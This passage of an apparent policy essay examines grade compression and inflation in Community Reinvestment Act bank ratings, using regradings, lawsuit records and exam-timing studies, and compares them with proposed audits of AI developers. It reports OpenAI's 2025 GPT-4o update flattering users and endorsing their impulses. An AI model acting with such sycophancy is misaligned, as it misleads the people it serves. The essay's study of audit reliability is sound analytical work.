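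The later fall in low ratings under the Community Reinvestment Act (CRA) is harder to interpret. A bank with a published low rating has a strong reason to lend more, so if the ratings worked as a deterrent, a burst of low ratings would be followed by a decline. The same pattern would appear if examiners relaxed once Congress lost interest. Stronger banks may also have absorbed weak ones. The United States had 9,943 banks in 1995 and just over 4,100 when the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, an association of more than 600 community groups, published *CRA Overhaul*. Lending to low- and moderate-income families grew after 1977, but the Federal Reserve told Congress in 2000 that it could not attribute all of the growth to the CRA, partly because lenders had become better at predicting which borrowers would default.

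The share of low ratings did not fall steadily either. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Grade Inflation Continues to Draw CRA Advocates’ Ire* (2002) reports that 25 of 860 exams in 2001, or 2.9 per cent, ended in a low rating. The same publication's *CRA “Needs to Improve” Grades Kept Increasing Through 2011* (2011) puts the share of Needs to Improve ratings at 0.64 per cent in 2003 and 1.67 per cent in 2009, after the financial crisis.

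Recent months look different again, at least at the FDIC. The agency gave low ratings to four of the 72 banks in Orrick's *FDIC releases July 2025 CRA evaluations* (2025) and none of the 60 in Orrick's *FDIC releases August 2025 CRA performance evaluations* (2025). It gave them to three of 58 banks in September, according to regreport.info's *Three banks ‘outstanding,’ three others ‘need improvement’* (2025), and two of 58 in October, according to regreport.info's *Dearth of banks earning ‘outstanding’ CRA ratings* (2026). In total, nine of 248 exams, or 3.6 per cent, ended in a low rating. That is about seven times the 2021 share for all agencies, though nine is a small number to base a comparison on.

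Outstanding ratings have also become rarer. Their share peaked at 26 per cent in 1996, according to FairPlay, which sells CRA analysis to banks and works from the official ratings. *Testimony of Gerron S. Levi* (Levi, 2020), a statement to Congress on behalf of the NCRC, puts the share at 10 per cent for 2018 and 7 per cent for 2019. Conti-Brown and Feinstein note that the average score has moved little, because the decline in top grades partly offset the decline in low ones.

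Top and bottom ratings have both become less common, leaving more banks in the middle. Simple inflation doesn't explain this well, because examiners who grew more generous every year would give more top grades. Some of the decline at the top may be the banks' own choice. FairPlay suggests that a small bank with no plans to expand gains too little from an Outstanding rating to justify the extra work.

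### How much a reader can learn from a rating

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, provides a measure of how much information is lost when ratings are compressed. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If examiners used the four ratings equally often, finding out a bank's rating would take two such questions, so each rating could convey up to 2 bits.

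Rare grades are more surprising than common ones. A grade that examiners give with probability *p* conveys log₂(1/*p*) bits, which comes to about 0.3 bits for a Satisfactory and 7.5 bits for a Substantial Noncompliance. The average, weighted by how often each grade occurs in Conti-Brown and Feinstein's data, is

0.14 × 2.84 + 0.82 × 0.28 + 0.03 × 5.06 + 0.0055 × 7.51 ≈ 0.82 bits.

In plainer terms, someone who guessed "Satisfactory" for every bank without opening a file would be right four times in five.

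The 0.82 bits is an upper limit. Examiners who assigned ratings at random in the same proportions would also score 0.82, but readers would learn nothing about anyone's lending. Each mistake an examiner makes reduces the amount readers actually learn.

The table applies the same calculation to other sets of ratings. The 1991 and 1996 distributions come from Thomas and the 2019 one from Levi.

| Exams | Outstanding | Satisfactory | Needs to Improve | Substantial Noncompliance | Upper limit (bits) |
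|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 9% | 80% | 10% | 1% | 0.97 |
| Small banks, January to September 1996 | 26.2% | 71.4% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 1.00 |
| 1990 to 2021 | 14% | 82% | 3% | 0.55% | 0.82 |
| 2019 | 7% | 91% | 2% | 0% | 0.51 |
| FDIC only, July to October 2025 | 3.6% | 92.7% | 3.6% | 0% | 0.45 |

By this measure, the 2019 ratings could convey about half as much information as the 1991 ratings. But the measure doesn't show which distinctions were lost. The most information the ratings could convey was nearly the same in 1991 and 1996, although examiners failed 11 per cent of banks in 1991 and 2.4 per cent in 1996. A regulator weighing a merger mostly needs to know whether a bank passed, and on that question the limit fell from 0.50 bits in 1991 to 0.16 bits in 1996.

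A bank's rating partly reflects its size. FairPlay found that between January 2017 and March 2026 examiners gave an Outstanding in 7.2 per cent of exams at the smallest banks and in 76.6 per cent at banks with more than $100 billion in assets. A Satisfactory is therefore normal for a small bank but disappointing for one of the largest. Comparing their ratings mostly shows which bank is bigger, which anyone can look up.

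These limits apply only to people who rely on the overall rating. Anyone who reads a large bank's written evaluation can also see how the bank did on each test.

### Comparison with bond ratings and Yelp reviews

Conti-Brown and Feinstein argue that grades need not cluster like this, and they give two examples of rating systems with more varied grades. The credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) rates how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Of the 21,514 ratings it issued to American banks and bank holding companies between 1990 and 2021, just under half were at the median grade of A, and 9.5 per cent were "speculative grade", S&P's label for riskier borrowers. Scores on the review site Yelp vary even more. Customers gave banks and other financial firms an average of 3.3 stars out of 5, with a standard deviation of 1.2, against 0.4 for CRA ratings on their four-step scale. Conti-Brown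 and Feinstein reason that because S&P and Yelp are businesses, their users must value grades that differ.

Some of the gap comes from scale length, since S&P has ten grades and Yelp nine. Reducing S&P's ratings to investment or speculative grade, and CRA ratings to pass or fail, removes this advantage. S&P's ratings could then convey up to 0.45 bits and CRA ratings up to 0.22, so a difference remains.

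The comparison with S&P has a more serious weakness. Conti-Brown and Feinstein report in a footnote that S&P puts about 44 per cent of all the American organisations it rates in speculative grade, against 9.5 per cent of banks. Banks do better partly because regulators force them to be sound. By the same reasoning, a law that forces banks to lend to poorer neighbourhoods should produce mostly good CRA ratings. Investors also want S&P's ratings to rank borrowers by risk, whereas a CRA exam tests whether a bank meets a legal duty and, like a driving test, need not rank those who pass. But regulators, customers and community groups do try to use CRA ratings to compare banks.

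The spread in Yelp's bank ratings may be mostly noise. Reviewers can score a bank on anything, and the article's examples include a foreign cheque that baffled the staff, a disputed overdraft fee and an easy-to-reach car park. If customers disagree because they had different experiences at the same branch, their scores will vary but contain little information about the bank.

Scores bunch together on other review sites too. Conti-Brown and Feinstein calculated that bestselling books on Amazon averaged 4.6 stars with a standard deviation of 0.2, which they attributed to readers buying books they expect to enjoy. As with the flying school, selection explains the high marks. On Goodreads, a site where people catalogue their reading, users give more middling scores than Amazon's customers, possibly because they are not trying to influence anyone's purchase. How people use a grade seems to affect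 how freely graders spread their scores, and a CRA rating can stop a merger.

The two comparisons show that readers can cope with a wide scale. But CRA examiners have wide differences to report only if the banks differ widely, and the banks' lending would show whether they do.

### How much lending differs between grades

The most direct evidence comes from NCRC's *Do CRA Ratings Reflect Differences in Performance*, which used a Federal Reserve database of about 6,300 exams from 2005 to 2017. NCRC calculated banks' median performance in their assessment areas for each score on the lending test. These scores can show differences among banks with the same overall rating of Satisfactory. NCRC left out Substantial Noncompliance because it had too few cases.

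| Score on the lending test | Median share of home loans going to LMI borrowers |
|---|---|
| Outstanding | 11.83% |
| High Satisfactory | 12.78% |
| Low Satisfactory | 10.43% |
| Needs to Improve | 2.13% |

The passing banks had similar results, though High Satisfactory banks were slightly ahead of Outstanding ones. The failing banks made hardly any of these loans. Other measures of ordinary lending showed a similar pattern. The share of home loans in LMI neighbourhoods rose by one or two percentage points from one passing grade to the next. For small-business loans in those neighbourhoods, High and Low Satisfactory banks differed by less than a point, while Low Satisfactory banks were more than five points ahead of those rated Needs to Improve.

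Gaps were much wider in community development lending. Among banks with $10 billion to $50 billion in assets, the median Outstanding bank had community development loans worth 3.97 per cent of its deposits, compared with 1.63 per cent for High Satisfactory banks and 0.41 per cent for Low Satisfactory ones. FairPlay's more recent figures fit this pattern. Of the 13 banks in its sample with more than $50 billion in assets and an Outstanding overall, 11 also had the top score for community development investment. FairPlay explains that banks in the same town have much the same mortgage applicants, but each bank chooses which projects to finance. It does not report how many Satisfactory banks had the top investment score, so its figures cannot show how much Outstanding and Satisfactory banks differ on that score.

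These medians don't account for differences between local markets. A bank in Los Angeles has fewer poor families who can afford a house than a bank in Des Moines, so the same 10 per cent could be a fine record in one place and a weak one in the other. Examiners adjust for this but the NCRC's table does not, and the adjustment would blur the differences between the medians even if every score were right. A bank can also make up for weakness on one measure with strength on another. The NCRC had a stake in the outcome, since in 2020 it was arguing against an OCC plan to replace the exam. It concluded that the system was not "fundamentally broken or arbitrary" but needed sharper measures. The large gap below Low Satisfactory supports its view that the system is not broken or arbitrary, and the narrow gaps above it support its call for sharper measures.

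Regulators' modelling suggests that banks differ more than their ratings imply. The 2023 rule that a court blocked would have used fixed thresholds to compare each large bank's lending with that of other lenders in the same area. NCRC's *CRA Overhaul* reports that the agencies applied the rule's retail lending test to data from 2018 to 2020 and estimated that 10.5 per cent of banks would have scored Outstanding, 47.2 per cent High Satisfactory, 33.2 per cent Low Satisfactory, 9 per cent Needs to Improve and 0.2 per cent Substantial Noncompliance. Ratings distributed this way could carry 1.7 bits of information, out of a possible 2.3 on a five-step scale.

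The estimate covers only one of several tests, though, and a bank could have made up for a poor score on it with better scores on the others. Regulators also chose the thresholds, and different ones would have produced more or fewer failures. The estimate shows that banks differed in ways the grades could have reflected, but not that 9 per cent of them deserved to fail.

### A dozen AI developers and one finding

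The Illinois audit could have even less varied results than any CRA exam. An auditor must state whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the Act. If auditors answer only yes or no, a finding can convey at most 1 bit of information on average, and only if half of all developers fail. If eleven developers in twelve passed, it would convey up to 0.41 bits. If all twelve passed, a reader who expected this would learn nothing from the finding. Larkmoor, the hypothetical developer that tested one of its four models after release, got the same finding as a rival would have for testing all four on time.

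Uniform passes could well be accurate, even if no auditor is lenient. The companies are large, have lawyers, and know more than a year ahead what auditors will check. Each also writes the safety framework it has to follow. One developer might promise strict limits and another loose ones. If both kept their promises, both auditors would be right to report substantial compliance, but readers would still not know which company was safer.

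With so few companies, a clean result would also be weak evidence of how strict the auditors were. If each of twelve developers independently had a one-in-ten chance of failing, all of them would pass in about 28 per cent of years. At a one-in-five chance, all would pass in about 7 per cent. A clean first year would therefore rule out only failure rates above roughly 22 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The national share of low CRA ratings never reached that level. Researchers could detect the drift in bank ratings because they had tens of thousands of exams, while a decade of Illinois audits would yield about 120 reports, many of them on the same companies.

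Whether audit reports distinguish between developers that pass will depend largely on what auditors write beside the finding. The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) summarises the Act as requiring an explanation of each deviation if the developer has not substantially complied. The Illinois General Assembly's text is broader, requiring a description of any material deviations, even at companies that pass. Larkmoor's late tests would appear in its report under the broader reading, but under the narrower one its report could look the same as its punctual rival's. The Act also requires "a description of whether" the developer complied, which would let an auditor give a more graduated answer than yes or no.

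Private grades of AI developers are far less compressed for now. The nine overall grades that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026 range from C+ to F and could carry up to 2.2 bits of information. On existential safety, however, the grades are compressed at the bottom of the scale, with six of the nine companies getting an F. Readers face the same difficulty as with the banks. The six companies may have equally poor plans for controlling much more capable AI, or the panel's standard may be so high that the shared grade hides real differences between them.

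## Telling inflated grades from deserved ones

A high pass rate is equally consistent with good banks and lenient examiners. To find out which explains it, someone has to assess the same banks again without relying on the examiner's verdict.

### One pass rate, two explanations

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much a pass depends on the examiners. Suppose that 70 per cent of firms are good and that examiners pass 95 per cent of the good ones. If they also pass a share *b* of the bad ones, the chance that a passing firm is good is

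(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × *b*).

Suppose a reader believes that 70 per cent of firms are good. If examiners pass 20 per cent of bad firms, 92 per cent of passing firms are good. If they pass 90 per cent of bad firms, the figure is 71 per cent, and the reader learns almost nothing from a pass.

Outsiders don't know *b*, and they don't know the share of good firms either. They see only the pass rate, which depends on both.

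| Firms that are good | Bad firms that pass | Pass rate | Passing firms that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 72.5% | 92% |
| 70% | 90% | 93.5% | 71% |
| 98% | 20% | 93.5% | 99.6% |

A pass rate of 93.5 per cent could mean that examiners are lenient and many firms are bad, or that examiners are strict and hardly any firms are bad. More data on pass rates would not settle which, so researchers have looked for direct evidence of how often bad banks pass. Thomas regraded banks, while Bradford (2022), in *Violating Your Way to an Outstanding CRA Rating*, looked up what examiners had written about banks later accused of breaking the law.

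### Grading 1,407 banks again

Thomas first tried this on 250 evaluations from 1990 and 1991, all with either very good or low ratings. Examiners gave 11 per cent of banks a low rating in 1991, and he concluded that about 25 per cent deserved one. But he had not read any Satisfactory evaluations and assumed that examiners had inflated those as much as the Needs to Improve ones.

The 1995 rules gave Thomas better material by introducing an exam of four lending tests for small banks, then those with less than $250 million in assets. On each test, the examiner decided whether the bank exceeded, met or did not meet the standard. He collected all 1,407 small-bank evaluations that regulators released in the first nine months of 1996 and redid every test.

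Each evaluation went through three rounds of review. A first analyst recorded the bank's figures and the examiner's scores, found a benchmark for each test, often in outside databases, and judged whether each score was too high. A senior analyst checked the calculations and replaced the first analyst's judgement where they disagreed. Thomas then reviewed everything, and his judgement was final. Some evaluations took less than an hour, but hundreds took several hours, and some required calls to the bank.

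The reviewers called a grade "inflated" if they had substantial evidence that it was one step too high, and "grossly inflated" if it was at least two steps too high. When they strongly suspected inflation but lacked the information to be sure, they called it "likely".

A bank in Georgia illustrates the method. Its examiners reported that it had lent out an average of 75 per cent of its deposits, called this "more than reasonable" and gave it the top score on that test. Thomas's team looked up the balance sheets for the end of 1995 and found that the bank had lent out 68 per cent, while the only other deposit-taking institution in town, which was about the same size, had lent out 81 per cent. Examiners from the same regional office had visited that competitor a few weeks earlier and also given it the top score, for an average of 84 per cent. OCC guidance reserved the top score for ratios at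 the high end of the local range, so Thomas lowered the Georgia bank's score to "meets". He would have changed its overall rating only if inflation across the tests clearly outweighed the examiners' conclusion.

The table gives his results with and without the "likely" cases.

| Grade | Thomas's benchmark | Inflated | Inflated, without "likely" cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of deposits lent out | Median of comparable lenders | 36.8% | 25.9% |
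| Share of loans inside the assessment area | 50% to meet the standard, 85% to exceed it | 7.4% | 6.8% |
| Loans to poorer borrowers and small firms | Their share of local families, businesses or farms | 52.0% | 41.7% |
| Loans in poorer neighbourhoods | Their share of local neighbourhoods | 36.0% | 31.8% |
| Overall rating | The four tests together, with local context | 47.1% | 32.1% |

About half of the inflated overall ratings were Outstandings that Thomas thought should have been Satisfactory, so those banks would have passed anyway. The more serious errors are passes that should have been failures. His counts imply 199 of these, or 326 with the "likely" cases. Correcting them would raise the share of low ratings from 2.4 per cent to about 17 per cent, or 26 per cent with the likely cases. Thomas preferred to count half of the likely cases, which gives 21 per cent.

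These counts give an estimate of *b*. Examiners passed 85 per cent of the banks that deserved a low rating on the narrower count and 91 per cent on the wider one, close to the rate for the lenient examiners in the Bayes example. On the narrower count, 83 per cent of all the banks were good, compared with 86 per cent of those that passed, so if Thomas was right, a reader learned very little from a pass.

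### How far to trust the second grade

Thomas's reviewers worked from the document that contained the examiner's rating, and knowing the rating could have biased them in either direction. They presumed the overall rating was right unless the evidence clearly showed otherwise, which favours agreement. But they were also looking for inflation, and Thomas, who directed them, had already published a book reporting it. American Banker interviewed him in a *Q&A* as a consultant with a new book on the subject, and he said that too many examiners were "too friendly with banks".

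The three rounds were not independent either, because each reviewer saw the previous reviewer's rating and could overrule it. Thomas does not report how often the reviewers disagreed. A better design would give two graders the same evidence without the original rating and compare their results. Raw agreement would still be misleading, since two graders who each passed 95 per cent of banks at random would agree about 90 per cent of the time.

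Whether a grade looks inflated can depend on the benchmark. Examiners gave a North Dakota bank the top score for lending to poorer borrowers, although poorer families received 17 per cent of its loans and made up 33 per cent of local families. Thomas called this gross inflation. His benchmark treats every family as a potential borrower, but many poor families cannot afford a mortgage or do not want one. If every other lender in the area also made 17 per cent of its loans to such families, the bank would have been average among its competitors. Thomas allowed for local circumstances, but he had to judge them from documents, whereas the examiners had visited the bank.

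His standards were demanding. When he applied a similar method to 31 large banks examined in 1996, he concluded that 52 per cent deserved low ratings, though only 13 per cent had received them. Under the regulators' blocked 2023 rule, itself stricter than the exam in use, only about 9 per cent of banks would have failed on their retail lending. The samples and periods differ, so his stricter standards may explain only part of the gap.

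Thomas found 663 inflated overall ratings and only a few that were too low. Careless examiners would have made mistakes in both directions. But a benchmark set too high would produce the same imbalance as lenient examiners, so the imbalance alone cannot show which was the cause.

Some of Thomas's evidence does not depend on his benchmarks. Federal guidance said that a small bank should not generally be rated Outstanding for its lending alone if it exceeded the standard only on the share of deposits it lent out and the share of loans it made locally. Thomas found 25 Outstanding banks with that pattern and five more that exceeded the standard on just one test, together 8 per cent of the 368 Outstanding ratings. Some of these banks may have earned the rating through optional tests of their investments and services. The guidance is also dated 21 October 1996, after regulators had released the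 last evaluation in the sample, so the examiners could not have been ignoring that text. On the strictest reading of the guidance, which requires a bank to exceed the standard on all four tests, as many as 83 per cent of the Outstanding ratings were undeserved.

The benchmarks also don't easily explain the differences between offices. Thomas judged 21 of 23 ratings from the Minneapolis Fed to be inflated, but only two of 19 from the FDIC's New York region. The Office of Thrift Supervision had the lowest rate of inflated ratings among the agencies, at 30 per cent, while the other three ranged from 45 to 52 per cent. A benchmark that was too strict everywhere would not by itself produce gaps like these, although one that suited cities better than farming areas might. The comparison between offices is therefore more convincing evidence of inflation than the national rate of 47.1 per cent.

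Thomas also used regression, which estimates how much of the variation in one quantity can be predicted from others. The four lending ratios together accounted for only 21 per cent of the variation in overall ratings, which he took as evidence that examiners were friendly. But if every examiner raised every grade by one step, and the scale had room for it, the ratios would predict the grades just as well as before. A weak relationship shows that examiners graded inconsistently or considered things the ratios leave out, but not that they graded generously.

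Regulators found a similar weakness two decades later. The OCC's *Community Reinvestment Act Regulations* (2020) describes an analysis of more than 1,500 evaluations of larger banks from 2006 to 2018, which found only a weak positive relationship between ratings and data on home, small-business and farm loans. Adding community development loans and investments explained some of the remaining variation in ratings. The OCC concluded that a bank's rating was "not a reliable indicator" of how much CRA activity it carried out. The OCC was then arguing to replace the system, but it had little reason to exaggerate the unreliability of grades it had given banks.

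### Violations that came to light later

Bradford avoided having to choose a lending benchmark by using legal cases. He searched the records of federal agencies, state attorneys general, city governments and private lawyers for claims that a bank had broken discrimination or consumer-protection law. He kept those that had ended in a judgment, verdict, settlement or official order, and left out disputes about a single customer unless they involved a general policy. This gave him 105 cases from 1992 to 2022. He then read the CRA evaluations covering the period of each violation, along with later ones in case examiners had taken the violation into account late.

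| Type of case | Cases | Examiners did not identify the violation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 105 | 85 (81%) |
| Discrimination in lending | 60 | 51 (85%) |
| Redlining | 23 | 21 (91%) |

Redlining should be the easiest of these to spot, because it shows up on a map. In 1999 the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago rated Old Kent Bank Satisfactory and reported no substantive violations of discrimination law. The Justice Department sued in 2004 over conduct between 1996 and 2000. According to its complaint, the bank had at least 53 branches in the Detroit metropolitan area by March 2000 but none in the city, where more than 81 per cent of residents were African American. The bank's assessment area surrounded Detroit but excluded it.

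Examiners sometimes saw the problem. According to the Justice Department's complaint against Centier Bank, in northern Indiana, the FDIC told the bank in 1999 that its assessment area broke the rules. The bank then expanded the area, and the FDIC rated it Satisfactory and reported no discrimination. A confidential examination of Flagstar Bank, which emerged at a trial, cited a discriminatory practice in how the bank appraised homes, while the public evaluation reported no violations. Bradford counts both banks among the missed cases, but the examiners had some of the evidence and gave the public a more favorable account, which better detection would not have prevented.

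The 81 per cent figure is the share of known violations that examiners had not identified in time, not the share of passing banks that broke the law. Bradford's 85 missed cases amount to roughly one for every 900 of the 78,642 exams that Conti-Brown and Feinstein counted between 1990 and 2021. But he could count only violations that somebody had discovered, so his cases don't show how many others there were.

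The selection can distort the result in either direction. Bradford's list can omit examiners' successes, because there may never be a lawsuit if they find a problem early and the bank fixes it, and it omits their failures when nobody finds the violation. The number of cases also depends on how hard the government looks for violations. Martinez (2026), in *Feds lose bid to terminate Lakeland Bank's redlining deal*, reported that federal officials had tried and failed to end a redlining settlement from the Biden years. A government with less interest in such cases would bring fewer of them, so fewer of its examiners' mistakes would become known.

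Bradford's definition of a miss is also strict. The Justice Department's case against SunTrust began with a referral from the Federal Reserve in 2009, so someone there had noticed a problem. He still counts it as missed because the CRA evaluation for the period mentions no violations. That is a fair test of the evaluation, but not of everything the regulator knew. A settlement is weaker evidence than a verdict, since a bank can settle without admitting wrongdoing.

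Backdated ratings make the comparison harder. In 2017, the OCC published an evaluation of Wells Fargo for a period that had ended in November 2012. It lowered the bank's rating from Outstanding to Needs to Improve, partly because of misconduct that had continued into 2016. The OCC examined the bank again in 2019, rated it Outstanding, and explained that it had already taken those violations into account. Anyone counting low ratings by year would find one for 2012 and conclude that examiners had caught the problem promptly.

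### The bankers' reply

Bibbs (2010), speaking for the American Bankers Association in *Testimony of Marie Mann Bibbs*, called a 99 per cent pass rate "succinct evidence" of success. She argued that banks face a test in the market every day, because those that do not serve their whole community do not prosper. Old Kent is a counterexample, as it grew from at least 18 branches in the Detroit area in 1996 to at least 53 in 2000 without opening one in the city.

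Her objection to using discrimination cases is stronger. She pointed out that other laws prohibit discrimination and the CRA has a different purpose. A bank could lend generously to poorer families and still charge Black borrowers more than white ones, so a violation does not prove that its lending to poorer families was bad. But the CRA rules require examiners to consider evidence of illegal discrimination before settling a rating, and they forbid assessment areas that reflect it. When examiners passed a bank whose assessment area illegally excluded minority neighbourhoods, they failed to apply their own rules, regardless of the bank's other lending.

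The banks' best argument is that the same lending would earn worse grades under the new rule. In her dissent, *Statement on the Community Reinvestment Act Final Rule*, Federal Reserve governor Bowman (2023) contrasted the 2023 rule's estimated failure rate with the roughly 1 per cent of banks rated Needs to Improve at the time. She objected that the agencies had not explained why satisfactory practices would stop being satisfactory. JD Supra's *New CRA Rule Is a Disaster for Banks*, an industry newsletter, reported that 9.6 per cent of banks would have failed under the new rule in the areas where they have branches, for the same lending in the same years, and concluded that regulators had raised the standard.

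This is right. Grading old work by a new standard measures how much the standards differ, and it reveals inflation only if the new one is closer to what the law requires. Congress never said how much lending was enough, so neither Thomas nor the regulators can prove that their standard is closer. But Bowman's argument also has a gap, because she offers the low number of failures as a sign that banks are meeting their obligations, and the reliability of that number is the point in dispute.

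### What could check an AI audit

Thomas could regrade banks because regulators publish evaluations that include many of the underlying figures. In Illinois, the public will see only a redacted audit report on each large AI developer, so anyone regrading a developer would need access to the same confidential files as the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent analysis of the quality of audits and publish the results. The independent reviewers could read the evidence before seeing the auditor's conclusion, which Thomas's team did not do.

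Incident reports would allow a check more like Bradford's. Suppose that 70 per cent of developers are good, that a good developer has a 5 per cent chance of a reportable incident in a year, and that a bad one has a 20 per cent chance. A year without an incident raises the chance that a developer is good only from 70 to 73 per cent, while an incident lowers it to 37 per cent. But developers report their own incidents, and if bad ones disclosed only half of theirs, a reported incident would lower the chance only to 54 per cent. Anyone checking an audit could therefore learn little from a year without incidents but a good deal from a single incident, if the developer disclosed it.

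Raw incident counts would mislead, however, because a company with more users has more chances to cause a reported incident, and one that monitors its models closely will find more to report. Investigators would do better to check, for each incident, what the last auditor wrote about the safeguard that failed. If an attacker used a model from Larkmoor, the hypothetical developer with the late tests, to get help with a biological weapon, investigators could check whether the auditor had warned about its testing, approved it or never looked at it. Illinois makes this easier in one respect than the OCC did with Wells Fargo. Developers must publish each report within 30 days of receiving it, so an auditor could not add a later incident to an earlier report without leaving a trace.

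Employees can reveal what an auditor never saw, as the confidential Flagstar examination revealed what the public evaluation had left out. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on safety risks and report serious dangers, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. This evidence has the same selection problem as lawsuits because it depends on somebody speaking up. Silence may mean that a company is careful or that its staff are afraid.

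Ordinary users have already contradicted a developer's own assessment of its model. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update had looked good on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. OpenAI went ahead although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Users soon found that it flattered them and endorsed their doubts and impulses, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. In a post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it admitted that the launch had been a mistake and that it had not tested specifically for sycophancy before release.

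The users' evidence showed that OpenAI had failed to measure the thing that went wrong, not that it had misreported its results. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had run its planned tests could have approved the release, much as an examiner who looked only at a bank's loan totals could have missed a city cut out of its map. The fault came to light quickly because it affected ordinary conversations with a great many people. Very few users would come across a model's willingness to help with a biological weapon, and those who did would have little reason to tell anyone.

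## Behaving well for the exam date

Examiners can correctly grade everything they see and still mislead the public if firms behave differently when they aren't being audited. Firms can do this through strategic timing, as when a restaurant has its staff scrub the kitchen the night before the health inspector comes.

Behaving well just before an exam helps less the further back the inspector looks. A health inspector judges a kitchen on the day of the visit, but CRA examiners read the loan records of a whole review period. When they visited Alder County, the hypothetical bank, in the last quarter of 2026, they looked at its loans from 2024 and 2025. Extra mortgages in the summer of 2026 would not have helped its rating that year. They would have counted at the next exam, along with every other loan from 2026, because one review period usually begins where the last one ended. A bank therefore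 has little to gain from a rush of lending before the visit, and no uncounted months in which it could neglect its lending.

Some banks seem to time their activity to exams. NCRC's *Myths and Facts* (2020) describes "churning", in which banks buy loans to poorer borrowers shortly before an exam. Economists have found that the largest banks also approve more mortgages around exams.

### Approvals rise around the exam

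*Did the Community Reinvestment Act (CRA) Lead to Risky Lending?* (Agarwal, Benmelech and colleagues, 2012) addresses the debate over whether the CRA helped cause the financial crisis. Most earlier studies had found little effect, but researchers could not observe how the same banks would have lent without the law. Exam dates provided a partial substitute for that comparison. Regulators examined banks with less than $250 million in assets about every five years and larger ones about every two. The schedule did not depend on local business conditions, and at any given time some banks in a town were facing an exam while their competitors were not.

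The economists took 94.5 million mortgage applications made between 1999 and 2009 and matched them to the dates of almost 12,900 exams. They then compared banks within the same census tract, a neighbourhood of a few thousand people, in the same month. In simplified form, their model is

*Y* = *f* + Σ *β*ₖ Beforeₖ + Σ *β′*ₖ Afterₖ + *γX* + *ε*

*Y* is 1 if the bank approved the application and 0 if it did not. The term *f* is a separate constant for each combination of neighbourhood and month, which removes anything that affects all lenders there at once, such as a factory closure. Beforeₖ is 1 if the bank was *k* quarters before an exam, and Afterₖ is 1 if it was *k* quarters after one, with *k* running from 1 to 3. *X* stands for the applicant's characteristics and *ε* for whatever remains. Each *β* is the gap in approval rates between banks near an exam and other banks in the same place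 and month.

The table gives these gaps in percentage points. On average, banks approved 72 per cent of all applications and 61 per cent of those from poorer neighbourhoods.

| Quarter | All neighbourhoods | Poorer neighbourhoods | Other neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third before the exam | +5.0 | +6.3 | +4.7 |
| Second before | +5.0 | +6.1 | +4.8 |
| Last before, including the exam month | +6.0 | +7.9 | +5.6 |
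| First after | +6.3 | +8.2 | +6.0 |
| Second after | +5.8 | +7.5 | +5.4 |
| Third after | +3.3 | +4.2 | +3.2 |

When the economists left the quarters after the exam out of the model, the rises before it were slightly smaller, at 4.0, 4.0 and 5.1 points. The pattern was no longer visible four quarters before or after an exam.

Some details suggest that banks were responding to the CRA. The rise was larger in poorer neighbourhoods, where every loan helps a bank's record. In other neighbourhoods only loans to poorer borrowers help, and the rise in the last quarter before the exam was 6.0 points for the lowest-income third of applicants and 3.5 points for the highest-income third. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that banks lend late rather than steadily because examiners must also check that a bank lends safely, and a loan made just before they arrive has had little time to go bad.

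Borrowers who got their loans around an exam were about 15 per cent more likely to fall behind on them within a year, but the absolute increase was small. *What Does the New Community Reinvestment Act (CRA) Paper Tell Us?* (2012) reports that the share of borrowers at least 90 days late was normally 1.2 per cent. For loans from the first quarter after an exam, it rose to 1.3 per cent in better-off neighbourhoods and 1.6 per cent in poorer ones. By comparison, default rates on true subprime mortgages exceeded 25 per cent.

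An examiner looking at credit scores might not have noticed any drop in the banks' standards. Average scores fell by only about 7 points, from 714, in poorer neighbourhoods, but the number of loans for which borrowers supplied little proof of income rose by 23 per cent. The extra late payments came mostly from loans made between 2004 and 2006, when private investors were buying up mortgages and a bank could sell a doubtful loan soon after the exam.

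### Doubts about the motive

Ellen Seidman, a former director of the Office of Thrift Supervision, and Mark Willis, who ran community development banking at JPMorgan Chase until 2008, replied in American Banker with *Stop Telling Canards About CRA*. They wrote that loans made in the three quarters on either side of an exam almost certainly come too late to affect the rating. They also wrote a longer response, *Debunking the CRA Myth Again* (2013), with Carolina Reid of the University of California, Berkeley, and three others. One of the three worked for the NCRC, a party to the political argument. According to Jawaid's *New report finds no evidence to discredit CRA in subprime housing boom*, the group urged policymakers to modernise the law rather than look for someone to blame.

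Brevoort (2022), in the Federal Reserve working paper *Does Giving CRA Credit for Loan Purchases Increase Mortgage Credit*, sides with Reid and her co-authors, citing their view that Agarwal and colleagues misunderstood the CRA. Agarwal and colleagues do make some errors. They describe the overall rating scale as having five steps when it has four, and place 84 per cent of exams at "Low Satisfactory", a score that exists only on the separate tests. They also count loans to minority borrowers among those the law rewards, although examiners classify borrowers by income. These errors do not change the approval rates, but the argument about motive depends on knowing what examiners reward.

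The timing of the peak is also hard to explain, because approvals were highest in the quarter after the exam, when new loans could no longer affect its result. Agarwal and colleagues point out that examiners often take more than two quarters to file their report, so a bank may not feel that the exam is over, and that managers who have told a whole company to lend more cannot reverse the instruction overnight. But a late report does not lengthen the period under review, and inertia would explain a slow decline better than a further rise, although the rise was small, from 6.0 to 6.3 points.

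The extra approvals would also have done little for a bank's score. Brevoort writes that the lending test focuses on the share of a bank's loans that goes to poorer borrowers and neighbourhoods, and approving more applications everywhere hardly changes that share. In the study, about 17 per cent of applications came from poorer neighbourhoods. These would account for 14.4 per cent of a bank's approved loans at ordinary approval rates, and 15.0 per cent with the increases from the last quarter before an exam. A gain of 0.6 points in one quarter would barely change the share over a review period of two or three years, even if that quarter fell within it. However, examiners also consider a bank's total lending, which the extra approvals would raise.

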